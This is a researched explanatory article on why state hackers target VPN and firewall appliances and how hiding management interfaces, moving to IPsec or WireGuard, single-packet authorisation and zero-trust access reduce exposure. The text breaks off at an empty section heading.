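# Taking VPNs, firewalls and management interfaces off the internet as a defence against state zero-days

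## Why state hackers enter through VPNs and firewalls

Edge devices are the firewalls, routers and virtual private network (VPN) gateways that sit between an organisation's network and the public internet. Staff use VPNs to reach internal systems from elsewhere. For years, state hacking groups, especially Chinese ones, have broken into companies and government bodies through flaws in these devices, often before the makers knew the flaws existed. Some owners have responded by hiding the devices from the internet or removing them. Others replace the VPN with services that check each user, device and application at every request, an approach known as zero-trust access. Governments have issued orders and guidance, and device makers have pledged to write safer software. How much these measures can achieve depends on why intruders target the devices.

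### The device and its two exposed parts

A firewall inspects traffic crossing an organisation's boundary and passes or blocks it according to rules. A router forwards traffic between networks. A VPN gateway sets up an encrypted tunnel to an employee's laptop, checks who the employee is, and lets the laptop's traffic through much as if the laptop were in the building. Many products do all three jobs. Makers mostly sell them as appliances, which are closed products whose owners cannot inspect the software or freely add to it.

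Two parts of such a device can be exposed, meaning reachable from the public internet by someone who has not logged in. The management interface is the web page, command line or programming interface that administrators use to configure the device. Only a few people need it, and they can reach it from inside the network, so its exposure is usually a choice or an oversight. The user gateway is the part that remote staff connect to. They connect from homes, hotels and airports, and a conventional VPN cannot distinguish employees from strangers until they try to log in, so it has to respond to connection attempts from anyone.

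A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its maker did not intend. An exploit is the code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the maker's fix. Google's yearly zero-day review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone exploited it maliciously before a patch was publicly available. If attackers first use a flaw after the patch is out, security firms call it an n-day. An attacker can exploit a pre-authentication flaw without logging in. A foothold is the first system inside an organisation that an intruder controls, and lateral movement is the intruder's progress from there to other systems.

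### What one flaw is worth

Suppose a hacking group has a pre-authentication flaw in the user gateway of a widely sold VPN appliance. The group does not need a stolen password or an employee who clicks on a link. It sends a malformed request, which the gateway reads because it must accept requests from unknown addresses. The device negotiates encryption, serves the login page and parses the reply before it has established who is connecting. To use a comparable flaw in an internal file server, the group would already need access to the internal network.

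An intruder who controls the gateway can capture users' passwords as they pass through it, read the further credentials often stored in its configuration, and use its routes into the internal network. Intruders who log in with stolen credentials are hard to tell from the accounts' owners. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes how the Chinese espionage group UNC5221 took valid credentials from a VPN appliance's configuration files and used them to log in to the VPN and move further into the network. Another Chinese group recorded traffic as it crossed network devices and extracted the passwords that older protocols send unencrypted.

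Detection is also unusually weak on VPN appliances and firewalls. Most cannot run endpoint detection, the software companies use on laptops and servers to record and flag suspicious activity. They also have little storage, so they keep few logs for investigators to examine. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the same report by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, gives a median of 122 days to discover an espionage intrusion, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network appliances, went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they no longer have the record of how it began.

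Once a group has a working exploit for an appliance, it can use it against any of the thousands of organisations that run the same product. Finding a flaw and developing an exploit is not always difficult. Charrier and colleagues found that missing input checks and incomplete authorisation were common among the exploited flaws in security and networking products. Many web-facing business appliances had command-injection flaws, where the device runs text supplied by an outsider as a command. Exploits for these flaws tend to work reliably, without the delicate manipulation of memory that a modern browser demands. Mandiant also notes that these devices run for long periods without a restart, receive patches late, and are sometimes missing from the owner's patching programme, so groups can keep using old flaws without looking for new ones.

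In practice, "a flaw" is often several flaws used together. Charrier and colleagues describe one such exploit, which Google's analysts collected in late 2025, against SonicWall's SMA 1000 series of remote-access appliances. The exploit first used a weakness in how the appliance generated login tokens to obtain a session as the built-in administrator. It then sent the management web application a forged data object, which the appliance unpacked without checking, and this allowed it to run commands under a limited account. A third flaw, in an internal service that outsiders could not contact directly, turned the limited account into full control. Only this third flaw was a zero-day when Google found the exploit. SonicWall had patched the token weakness in January 2025 and the unpacking flaw in March 2024, but it fixed the unpacking flaw silently and without a public identifier, so owners had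 no special reason to hurry to install that patch. The chain ran through the management application, which remote staff don't need to reach. Google does not attribute the exploit to a state.

Exploits of this kind come through a pipeline. In outline, researchers find flaws, contractors turn some of them into dependable tools, state agencies acquire the tools and set the targets, and hacking groups use the tools and pass them on. Outsiders mostly see the last stage. Charrier and colleagues report that zero-day exploits used to stay with the best-resourced groups, but a growing number of separate Chinese groups now exploit the same flaws close to the date of disclosure. They infer from this timing that the groups have become better at developing and sharing exploits, but they have not observed the sharing itself. Their review also points to a possible new source of exploits. In the 2025 BRICKSTORM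 campaign, operators linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents. Attackers could search a product's source code for further flaws, which would then threaten the maker's customers. Google presents this as a possibility and does not report a zero-day that came from stolen code.

### Google's count for 2025

Google's analysts tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 (48%) were in enterprise technology, the highest number and share they have recorded. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of those 43. The analysts identified 14 zero-days as affecting edge devices, but they warn that the true number is probably higher, because the lack of endpoint detection on these devices both attracts intruders and makes their attacks harder to detect.

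The figure of 14 out of 90 understates how heavily state espionage groups target edge devices, because the total mixes very different kinds of attacker. Operating systems for computers and phones made up 39 of the 90, and much of the trade in phone exploits belongs to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spyware to governments. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to the espionage groups targeted edge devices and security appliances. China's groups were the most prolific, with at least 10 zero-days, twice as many as in 2024 and slightly fewer than the 12 in 2023.

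These numbers are small and cover only cases that were detected, disclosed and attributed, so a change of two or three from one year to the next means little. The ranking, however, has been stable for a long time. In *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way*, the review for 2022, Sadowski and Charrier (2023) attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state groups, more than half of those they could tie to espionage. State and criminal groups target the same vulnerable edge devices, according to *Edge Infrastructure Under Siege* (2026), SentinelOne's joint study with the security firm Tenable.

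### Minus seven days

Installing patches quickly gives limited protection when attackers exploit flaws before, or soon after, the patches are released. Mandiant measures this with the "time to exploit", the mean number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw, calculated each year for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A flaw first exploited ten days before its patch counts as minus ten. By Mandiant's account, the mean was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives five days for 2023, down from 32 in 2021 and 2022.

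A mean of minus seven days can include flaws that attackers first exploited well before the patch and others they exploited only after it. For example, four hypothetical flaws first exploited 40 days before the patch, 10 days before it, 2 days after it and 20 days after it have a mean of minus seven. An owner who patched quickly might have been in time for the last two.

The mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a second-hand account of the 2023 analysis, reports that the five-day figure left out 15 flaws that attackers took up unusually late, and that including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. Late cases probably also explain a good part of the mean's long decline. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an early Mandiant study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, found that attackers had exploited 58% of them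 before a patch existed. By 2023 that share had risen to 70%, or 97 of 138 flaws, a modest change compared with how far the mean fell. The share exploited late changed more. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, another report on the 2023 data, says that in earlier years at least a quarter of the flaws went unexploited for more than six months after disclosure, while in 2023 only two of the patched flaws did.

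The published mean has errors in both directions. Mandiant can only use the first exploitation that somebody noticed and dated, and where a report says only "mid-July", its analysts assume the latest plausible day. The true dates are therefore earlier, and the true mean lower, than the published ones. Better detection, however, uncovers zero-days that would have gone unrecorded in 2018, which lowers the mean even if attackers behave exactly as before. A recent year also looks faster than it will in hindsight, because the data does not yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit years later. The mean covers all kinds of software, not just appliances. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found that attackers had exploited more than 60% of the network and security appliance flaws in its 2023 sample as zero-days, which is at least consistent with Mandiant's overall share.

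Minus seven is therefore better read as a rough indicator than as a measurement. The conclusion that matters for defence rests on the zero-day share, which is more reliable. An owner who installed every patch the minute it was released would still have been exposed to the first attacks on 97 of the 138 flaws of 2023. In June 2026 Cisco disclosed a flaw in Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, a product for administering networks. Poireault (2026), in *Cisco Vulnerability Exploited Months Before Disclosure, Google Warns*, reports that attackers had used it as early as March. No patching schedule could have protected owners during those months. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already in. Credentials that the intruder copied continue to work until someone changes them, and Kutscher notes that backdoors on appliances routinely survive standard clean-up and restarts.

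Patching is still worthwhile, because the time to exploit is measured to the first known victim, and most organisations are not the first victim. But more groups start exploiting a flaw soon after it becomes public. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), based on attack reports from servers that run the company's software, followed 332 exploited flaws. Attacks on 36% of them began within a day of publication, and on another 27% within the week. For a further 22%, the first attack came between the eighth and the thirtieth day, late enough for a prompt owner to have patched first. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by CrowdStrike, another security firm, that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes. That percentage is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's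 finding for 2023 that 72% of flaws with such code had no known exploitation, unless CrowdStrike counted only flaws that were eventually exploited.

Some flaws in edge devices give owners more time. In 2023 attackers were slow to exploit a serious flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, although exploit code was public, because a working attack had to get past several memory protections and a custom encoding scheme. It is doubtful that such delays will last. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and the counts for 2025 predate most of that change.

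Fast patching protects the many organisations that attackers reach after a flaw is disclosed, but it does much less for the few that a state group considers valuable enough to use a zero-day against. Those few need defences that work while the flaw is still unknown. Charrier and colleagues recommend separating firewalls and VPNs from critical internal systems, so that an attacker who compromises the device cannot reach those systems from it. They also recommend not exposing a device's network ports to the internet unless strictly necessary. An attacker who cannot send a request to the vulnerable code cannot exploit it from outside, whether or not a patch exists.

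## Engineering analysis: hiding management interfaces and replacing SSL VPNs

The owner of a firewall can work out which parts of its software an outsider can send data to, even without knowing where the next zero-day will be. Any design for remote access can therefore be tested by asking what code a stranger on the internet can still reach before logging in. This involves following a packet from arrival and noting every program that handles it until the device either identifies the sender or discards the packet.

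In a simple model, the reachable code has to shrink a great deal before a gateway is likely to have no exploitable flaws. If such flaws occur at random, with an average of ρ per thousand lines, then L thousand lines contain ρL flaws on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−ρL). With a hypothetical ρ of 0.05, a gateway with 100,000 reachable lines has five flaws on average and a more than 99% chance of at least one. Halving the code lowers that chance only to 92%, while cutting it to 4,000 lines lowers it to 18%. Real flaws cluster in old or careless code, so these figures are not estimates for any product. But a state group needs only one flaw, so a modest cut in the code may only lengthen its search.

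### Restricting the management interface

A firewall's management interface is usually a web application with its own web server, login handling and scripts. When an administrator opens it, the browser sends a packet asking to connect, the device answers, and the browser confirms. The two sides set up encryption and exchange web requests only after these three steps. Access restrictions act on the first packet. If the device has a dedicated management port, the owner connects it to a separate internal network with no route from the internet, so an outsider's packet never reaches it. If the interface shares a port with other traffic, the owner lists the few addresses that may connect, and the device drops packets from all others. An outsider can forge a listed address, but the device's answer then goes to the real holder of that address, so the connection never completes.

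Filtering access to the management interface by source address puts the whole management application out of a stranger's reach. The packet filter is still exposed, but it reads only a few fixed fields, and a firewall has to run it anyway. Everything else the device offers to the internet also stays exposed, above all the user gateway. An intruder who controls a machine at a permitted address can still connect, so many owners permit only a jump box, a locked-down computer through which all administrators must pass. In *Selecting and Hardening Remote Access VPN Solutions* (2021), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) go further. They advise against letting administrators reach the interface through the remote-access VPN at all, since an intruder with stolen administrator credentials could take the same route.

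Keeping management interfaces off the internet adds only a small ongoing burden. Someone has to maintain the management network and the jump box, and an administrator who enters a wrong address rule may have to travel to the device to undo it. An outside contractor who looks after the firewall needs a fixed address, but ordinary staff notice no change. The small burden helps explain why governments recommend the measure so readily. Finland's cyber security centre, NCSC-FI (2025), told owners of network devices to take management interfaces off public networks, and in the United States, Binding Operational Directive 23-02 requires federal civilian agencies to restrict theirs.

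### Two Palo Alto Networks flaws

In 2024 attackers exploited a serious zero-day in each of the two exposed parts of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, the second of them in the management interface. Rapid7 (2024) reported that the company advised customers on 8 November to secure their management interfaces amid unverified rumours of a flaw, and confirmed late on 14 November that attackers were exploiting one. CISA's *Palo Alto Networks Emphasizes Hardening Guidance* (2024) passed the advice on to American organisations. On 18 November the company released a fix and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-0012.

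The flaw allowed anyone who could reach the management web page to become an administrator without a password. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS* (2024) rates it 9.3 on the industry's ten-point severity scale if the interface is open to the internet, and 5.9 if only a jump box can connect. These scores come from a formula, not from counts of attacks. The dates are better evidence for restricting access, because an owner who acted on the warning of 8 November closed the route from the internet ten days before a patch existed, without knowing what the flaw was.

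Many owners did act. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, counted about 11,000 exposed interfaces on 10 November and about 2,700 on 20 November, according to SecurityWeek. A patched interface still appears in such a scan, so most of this three-quarters fall must come from owners who restricted or disconnected the interface. The first count came two days after the first warning, and the number before the warning may well have been higher. In the week of the lower count, the scanning company Censys reported 13,324 exposed interfaces, not all of them vulnerable, according to The Hacker News (2024). The two organisations must have identified interfaces differently or counted on different days, so the trend in Shadowserver's counts is more useful than either organisation's total.

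Shadowserver also found signs of compromise on about 2,000 firewalls. Palo Alto Networks told Cybersecurity Dive that the number was smaller but did not give a figure. If Shadowserver was right, and all 2,000 were among the 11,000, attackers compromised nearly one exposed firewall in five. The journalist Dan Raywood reported that, according to the company, fewer than 0.5% of its firewalls had an exposed interface. That share would imply more than 2.2 million firewalls in service if 11,000 interfaces were exposed, or more than 540,000 if 2,700 were. The company may therefore have been giving the share after most owners of exposed firewalls had closed off the interface. Either way, the great majority of owners had kept the interface off the internet, and CVE-2024-0012 gave an outsider no direct way into their firewalls.

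CVE-2024-3400 was a flaw in GlobalProtect, the user gateway on Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The security firm Volexity discovered intruders exploiting it in April 2024, traced their first attempts to 26 March, and thought they were probably state-backed. GlobalProtect accepted a session identifier from any visitor and stored a file under that name without checking it. A routine job later ran part of the name as a command. Palo Alto Networks gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Isolating the management interface did not protect against it, because the malicious request arrived on the port that staff use to connect. Limiting that port to a few addresses would have shut out the travelling employees who need it.

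A VPN's network interface can also expose the firewall's management interface. GlobalProtect did not contain CVE-2024-0012, but some owners had attached a management profile to the network interface that served GlobalProtect. That setting put the management web page back on the internet, typically on port 4443, alongside the staff login on port 443. Owners who believe the management interface is private therefore have to check from outside their network whether it can be reached.

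### From SSL VPN to IPsec

The user gateway has to accept packets from unknown addresses, so the remaining option is to reduce what it does with them. An SSL VPN carries remote access over TLS, the web's encryption protocol, whose predecessor was called SSL. The laptop connects to port 443, sets up encryption and sends ordinary web requests. TLS normally verifies only the server's identity, so anyone can open an encrypted channel. Before login, the gateway's web server provides the login page, handles cookies, and may check the visitor's device or offer software to download. Each vendor implements these functions, and the tunnel that follows, differently. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in August 2026 attackers were exploiting a pre-login flaw in Cisco firewalls that could let one crafted web request to the SSL VPN service put a device out of action.

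IPsec is a set of open standards for encrypting network traffic, and IKEv2 is the standard procedure by which two computers agree on the keys. In its basic form it takes four messages, sent over UDP, a protocol for single packets that needs no prior connection:

1. The laptop sends a list of encryption methods it supports, a public value for computing a shared key, and a random number.
2. The gateway chooses a method and returns its own public value and random number. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, although neither has identified the other.
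3. The laptop sends its identity, usually a certificate, and a signature to prove that the certificate is its own. This message is encrypted.
4. The gateway checks the proof and returns its own.

A separate packet format, ESP, then carries the traffic. Passwords or one-time codes add further messages before the end of the login.

Replacing an SSL VPN with IPsec removes the web server, the login page and the vendor's custom tunnel from the reachable code, if the owner switches them off. In 2021, NSA and CISA advised owners to avoid SSL VPNs, accept only UDP ports 500 and 4500 and ESP packets from outside, and disable the fallback to TLS that some products use when IPsec fails. The program that handles IKEv2 remains reachable. Its weak point is the third message, because anyone can complete the key agreement in the first two. The gateway therefore has to decrypt and read an identity and a certificate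 from a sender it hasn't authenticated, and certificates have a complicated format.

In May 2024 the cyber security centre of Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) advised all organisations to replace SSL VPNs, preferably with IPsec and IKEv2, by the end of 2025. The deadline for organisations under the Security Act, which protects national security interests, was the end of 2024. NSM's *Risiko 2025* (2025) explains that NSM had long warned of critical flaws in SSL VPN products, that attackers had repeatedly exploited them, and that several Norwegian organisations had had devices compromised. NSM also thought further zero-days in these products likely. According to the report, two flaws in Ivanti's VPN product affected only a small number of organisations worldwide while they were secret, but far more, including some in Norway, two days after they became public in January 2024.

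NSM conceded that IPsec products can also have flaws, but argued that they have a smaller attack surface and tolerate fewer configuration errors. The second point presumably means that a badly configured IPsec tunnel tends to fail, whereas a badly configured SSL VPN would run insecurely. TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* lists the practical steps: reconfigure or replace the gateway, move users to IPsec, switch off the SSL VPN and verify that it no longer responds, block incoming TLS traffic to the server, and have users log in with certificates. Where IPsec was impossible, the centre suggested 5G mobile broadband.

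Fortinet then took the choice away from many of its customers. FortiOS 7.6.3, the firewall software it released on 17 April 2025, has no SSL VPN tunnel mode on any model, according to BOLL's *FortiOS 7.6.3* (2025), a notice from a Swiss distributor. Tunnel mode carries a laptop's traffic in general. Fortinet's *FortiOS 7.6.7 Release Notes* still list tunnel mode as replaced. Web mode, which gives access to internal services through a browser, remains on larger models as "agentless VPN", and an owner who enables it exposes web code to strangers again. Fortinet had already dropped both modes from its smallest devices. Its *SSL VPN to dial-up VPN migration* warns that upgrading a model with 2GB of memory or less to version 7.6.0 or later deletes the SSL VPN configuration. The upgrade to 7.6.3 also doesn't convert old tunnel settings, according to *SSLVPN tunnel mode* (2025), a support notice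 that a customer, yeowkm99, posted on Fortinet's forum. An administrator who upgrades without preparing can cut off the whole remote workforce, which is a reason to postpone an upgrade that also contains security fixes.

IPsec takes more work to run than an isolated management interface, and staff notice the difference. According to pratikjha01 (2025), in *SSL VPN quo vadis?*, hotels and other public networks often block IPsec, and some home connections that translate between older and newer types of internet address break it. The post, on the same forum, is by an administrator whose customers had moved to SSL VPN years earlier for these reasons. One forum post cannot show how common the problem is. Fortinet's solution lets IPsec run over TCP port 443, which nearly every network permits because the web uses it. This departs from the short list of ports that NSA and CISA recommend, and it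 adds another layer of packets for the gateway to interpret. Migration also requires a new configuration on every device. Jönköping University's *New VPN Solution* (2026), a notice of a completed move from SSL VPN to IPsec, tells users that the university's own computers will receive the new configuration automatically, while phones and personal computers need reconfiguring.

### Flaws in IKE

Within months of Fortinet's change, attackers were exploiting an IKEv2 service. In September 2025 the firewall maker WatchGuard disclosed CVE-2025-9242, a flaw in the program that handles IKEv2 on its Firebox appliances, and on 21 October WatchGuard (2025) added that it had evidence of active exploitation. The flaw was in the weakest part of the design, the code that processes a login before the user is authenticated. The program copied the identity in the laptop's encrypted login message into a fixed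 520-byte space without checking its length, so an overlong identity overwrote neighbouring memory and could give the sender control of the device. The gateway's check of users' certificates offered no protection because, as a researcher at the security firm watchTowr put it in The Hacker News (2025), "that validation happens after the vulnerable code runs". Shadowserver estimated that some 73,000 devices were susceptible on 20 October.

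Owners who followed NSA and CISA's advice on ports exactly would still have been vulnerable to a flaw in WatchGuard devices. NCSC NZ's *CVE-2025-9242 affecting WatchGuard Fireware OS* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's cyber security centre, reports that the flawed service faces the internet on UDP ports 500 and 4500, the two that NSA and CISA tell owners to leave open. Deleting the staff VPN did not always remove the risk, because attackers could still reach the flaw if the device had an IPsec link to a branch office. For devices that had only branch links to fixed addresses, WatchGuard offered a workaround that secured access to those links. NSA and CISA recommend a list of permitted addresses for the same situation, but travelling staff have no fixed address to list.

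Two months later attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-14733, another memory flaw in the same program. WatchGuard's advisory (2025) describes intruders who copied the device's configuration file and, in some cases, its database of local management users, but it does not attribute the attacks to a state. More flaws followed on 27 August 2026. WatchGuard's *Fireware OS Pre-Authentication Stack Buffer Overflow in iked Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026) and *Fireware OS Pre-Authentication Heap Buffer Overflow in iked Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026) both describe critical memory errors that an attacker can trigger without logging in. *Fireware OS Out-of-Bounds Read in iked Allows Unauthenticated Denial of Service (DoS)* (2026) describes a less severe flaw, in which an attacker completes the opening key agreement, which requires no credentials, and then sends a malformed encrypted message that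 crashes the program.

Check Point's case of June 2026 is weaker evidence against Norway's advice because the flaws were in IKEv1, the obsolete version that IKEv2 replaced. Check Point's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a login bypass, CVE-2026-50751, that attackers were already using, and a second flaw, affecting links between sites, that they were not known to have used. Rapid7's *Critical Check Point VPN Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild (CVE-2026-50751)* (2026) explains that the bypass worked only where the gateway still had IKEv1 enabled, accepted old client software and did not require a certificate from the connecting machine. A certificate requirement would therefore have stopped this attack, unlike the one in WatchGuard's case.

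The Dutch cyber security centre's advisory, NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Check Point Remote and Mobile Access VPN-producten* (2026), dates the first detected exploitation to 7 May, a month before the fix, and mentions one case that ended in ransomware. It gives the bypass a severity of 6.9 where Check Point gives 9.3, which shows how much such scores depend on who calculates them. For an owner planning a migration, "IPsec" is too loose an instruction, because a gateway that still accepts the old version keeps the old code reachable.

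Defenders of Norway's advice can accept all of this and still argue that a standard protocol gives attackers less to target. NSA and CISA support part of that argument, saying that custom features add risk even when the underlying encryption is sound, and that outside laboratories can test a product against a published standard. A gateway that runs only IKEv2 also has no login page, web scripts or file-sharing portal for a stranger to attack. Its flaws may also tend to be memory errors like WatchGuard's, which generally take more skill to exploit than the command injection common in appliances' web code.

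The reply is right about the direction of the difference, but nobody has measured its size. A count of exploited flaws in IPsec and SSL VPNs would favour IPsec partly because attackers have concentrated on SSL VPNs, and they will probably follow organisations that migrate. A standard also specifies only the messages, so each vendor may still write its own program to read them, and WatchGuard's run of errors in a single program suggests that some of this code has had little scrutiny. Moving to IPsec looks worthwhile against criminals and groups that reuse public exploits. It probably still leaves too much code reachable from the internet to protect an organisation from a state group willing to spend months searching for a flaw.

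### WireGuard

Jason Donenfeld designed WireGuard, an open-source VPN protocol, to need very little code. The original Linux version has fewer than 4,000 lines, not counting the encryption routines it borrows from the operating system, while common IPsec packages have hundreds of thousands. Much of the reduction comes from using one fixed set of encryption methods, which removes the need for negotiation, and from not using certificates. Instead, the owner gives the gateway a list of permitted public keys in advance and gives each laptop the gateway's public key.

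To connect, the laptop sends one UDP packet of fixed length. It contains a fresh public value, the laptop's long-term public key and a timestamp, the last two encrypted, and a short authentication code that only a sender who knows the gateway's public key can compute. The gateway checks this code first and drops the packet without replying if it is wrong. Otherwise, it carries out the key agreement, decrypts the laptop's key, looks for it on the list and checks that the timestamp is newer than the last one it accepted, which prevents replay of old packets. If the laptop passes, the gateway sends a single reply and traffic can begin.

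A stranger without the gateway's public key can therefore reach only a length check and one calculation. Every employee's laptop holds a copy of the key, so it is not much of a secret, and someone who obtains it can make the gateway do the key agreement and decryption as well. Even then, the input consists of a few fixed-size fields, which leaves little room for the kind of error that WatchGuard made. Because the gateway does not reply to strangers, a scanner cannot distinguish it from an address where a firewall discards everything. A group with a new exploit therefore cannot find targets by probing the internet, as it can with SSL VPN login pages. The small amount of code can still contain errors, however, and the Linux version runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

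The owner has to provide the functions that WireGuard omits. It has no user names, passwords or one-time codes, and a key copied from a laptop works until an administrator removes it from the list. Commercial products built on WireGuard add a service to distribute keys and log users in, and that service needs the reachable-code test too. WireGuard does not work on networks that block UDP. Its fixed encryption methods also lack approval under FIPS, the US government's standard for encryption products, which NSA and CISA ask for in a VPN. That rules it out for many public bodies and their contractors.

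### Gateways that open after a signed packet

An organisation that has to keep its present gateway can hide it instead with single-packet authorisation. The firewall in front of the gateway drops every incoming connection by default. To get through, the employee's software sends one UDP packet containing the address it is connecting from, the service it wants, a timestamp and some random data. The software encrypts the packet and either signs it or authenticates it with a shared secret. In fwknop, an open-source implementation by Michael Rash, a small program reads copies of arriving packets without opening a port and never replies. It verifies the packet, checks that it isn't a repeat, and adds a firewall rule that allows connections from that address to that service, usually for about thirty seconds. The laptop then logs in to the VPN as usual, and the firewall keeps the established connection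 open after the rule expires.

The gateway's own code, however large or badly written, is unreachable until a valid packet arrives. This would have prevented a stranger from sending a request to GlobalProtect's session handling or WatchGuard's certificate code. The program that captures and verifies the packets remains reachable. A flaw in it would be serious because it needs permission to change firewall rules. It also has far fewer users and reviewers than WireGuard.

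The opening also applies to a public address, which hotels, offices and mobile networks often share among many users. For those thirty seconds, any of these users can reach the gateway and whatever flaws it has. An intruder targeting an employee could wait for that moment on the same hotel network. WireGuard does not have this gap, because it ties every packet to a key.

Each employee's device needs extra software, a key and a reasonably accurate clock, and if a network loses or blocks the packet, the connection fails without telling the employee why. Most appliances don't let their owners install the program that checks the packet, so it has to run on another machine in front, which becomes an edge device to patch and monitor. Vendors of zero-trust access offer to take over this job. The organisation's network then accepts no incoming connections, and an access broker in the vendor's cloud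 receives them instead.

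## Engineering analysis: zero-trust access

Zero-trust access began as a way to limit what intruders could reach inside a corporate network, rather than as a response to flawed VPN appliances. In late 2009 hackers stole intellectual property from Google in Operation Aurora, which is usually linked to the Chinese government. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, recalled that the company had been building high walls, and that anyone who got past them had wide access inside. Google responded with its BeyondCorp programme. Ward (2014) announced in *BeyondCorp* that Google was removing its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Employees could then work from any network without a VPN.

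The main purpose of Google's zero-trust design was to limit lateral movement. Google put a checkpoint in front of its applications and let employees reach it from anywhere, instead of hiding the applications behind a closed boundary. Many commercial services combine such a checkpoint with connections that start only from inside the organisation. The claim that zero-trust access removes an organisation's exposure depends on those outbound connections.

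### Google's checkpoint

BeyondCorp grants access based on the user and the device, regardless of whether they are on the company's network. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a device inventory that draws on more than 15 data sources and takes in about three million changes a day. A program uses this inventory to assign each device to a trust tier, and each application has a minimum tier. A laptop with an encrypted disk and the latest security patches may qualify for a high tier. If it lacks some minor patches, it drops to a middle tier, and if its antivirus software reports an infection, it may reach only the services that can repair it. A certificate identifies the device but does not by itself grant access.

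Requests for web applications go through the Access Proxy, which Google built by extending the servers that already handled encryption for those applications. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the proxy identifies the user and the device, applies company-wide rules, logs the request and passes it on. Each application controls finer permissions, such as who may change a particular record. When a plug-in shipped with the Chrome browser was found to have a zero-day, Google added one rule that sent out-of-date browsers to a page with update instructions, and it took effect across the whole company within 30 minutes.

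This took a lot of work. Typing errors in asset records locked employees out, and repairs that moved parts between machines corrupted the inventory. Some older software was written for a direct network connection, so Google had to write helper programs for both ends of the connection. As exceptions accumulated, it became harder to explain to employees why the system had refused a request.

### NIST's model

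The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned designs of this kind into a general model in SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). The model divides the work among three components. The policy engine decides whether a given user on a given device may reach a given resource. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path. The policy enforcement point sits in that path and passes only the traffic the administrator has approved.

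The engine can work from a checklist, refusing access if any item fails, or from a weighted score that has to exceed a threshold. It can also evaluate each request alone or against the user's recent behaviour. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the same account suddenly requests more than 100, an engine that evaluates each request alone would approve them all, because each is within the officer's role, but one that tracks earlier requests can raise an alert. A stricter engine also wrongly refuses some requests, and Rose and colleagues expect a period of tuning in which employees cannot reach things they need.

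Under the model's network requirements, applications must not accept arbitrary connections from the internet, and outsiders may not even be able to discover them. But employees' devices must be able to reach an enforcement point, so some component still has to face the internet if people work from homes and hotels. The model allows either the organisation or a cloud provider to run that component.

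### One request, from laptop to application

In June 2024 CISA, the FBI, two New Zealand agencies and Canada's cyber security centre encouraged organisations to consider moving from conventional VPNs to zero-trust access. CISA's *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security* (2024) describes an access broker that checks the user's identity and the access rules, and can also monitor the device's condition and location. To see what changes, suppose an employee in a hotel wants to open a payroll application on a server in the company's office.

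Before the employee does anything, a small program called a connector, running on a machine near the payroll server, opens an encrypted connection outward to the broker in the vendor's cloud and keeps it open. To the office firewall, this looks like a browser visiting a website. Firewalls normally allow replies on connections that began inside the network, so the owner needs no rule admitting inbound connections and no port listening for them. A VPN gateway, by contrast, has to listen at a public address where anyone can try to connect.

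When the employee opens the payroll application, software on the laptop catches the request and sends it to the broker. With a VPN, the laptop would contact the office's own public address, and the vendor's login code would run on the company's appliance.

The broker now has to identify the employee, so it sends the employee's browser to the identity provider, the service that holds the company's accounts and checks logins. The employee enters a password and touches a security key. The identity provider then issues a signed statement of who the employee is, often in a format called SAML. The browser carries the statement back to the broker, which checks the signature. Many VPNs use the same identity provider in the same way, so this step may not change.

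Zero-trust access also checks the device. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft practical guide, lists the device's health and credentials as things to check, along with the user's role, location and usual behaviour and the sensitivity of the resource. If a security chip in the laptop holds the private key for its certificate, a thief who copies the certificate cannot use it to impersonate the laptop. A VPN can require a certificate too, and some check for patches, but usually only at login. Under zero-trust access the checks continue during the session, and under CISA's guidance the login process starts again if the user requests another application.

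If the answer is yes, the broker sends an instruction down the connection the connector has been holding open. The connector contacts the payroll server, and the broker links the employee's connection to the connector's. The employee can now use payroll but has no route to the file server beside it. A conventional VPN would have given the laptop an address on the internal network, from which it could try any machine the firewall's rules did not block. CISA acknowledges that some VPNs can enforce narrow rules too, but even a well-configured VPN has to accept connections from the internet, whereas the connector opens its connection outward to the broker.

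### Running the proxy oneself

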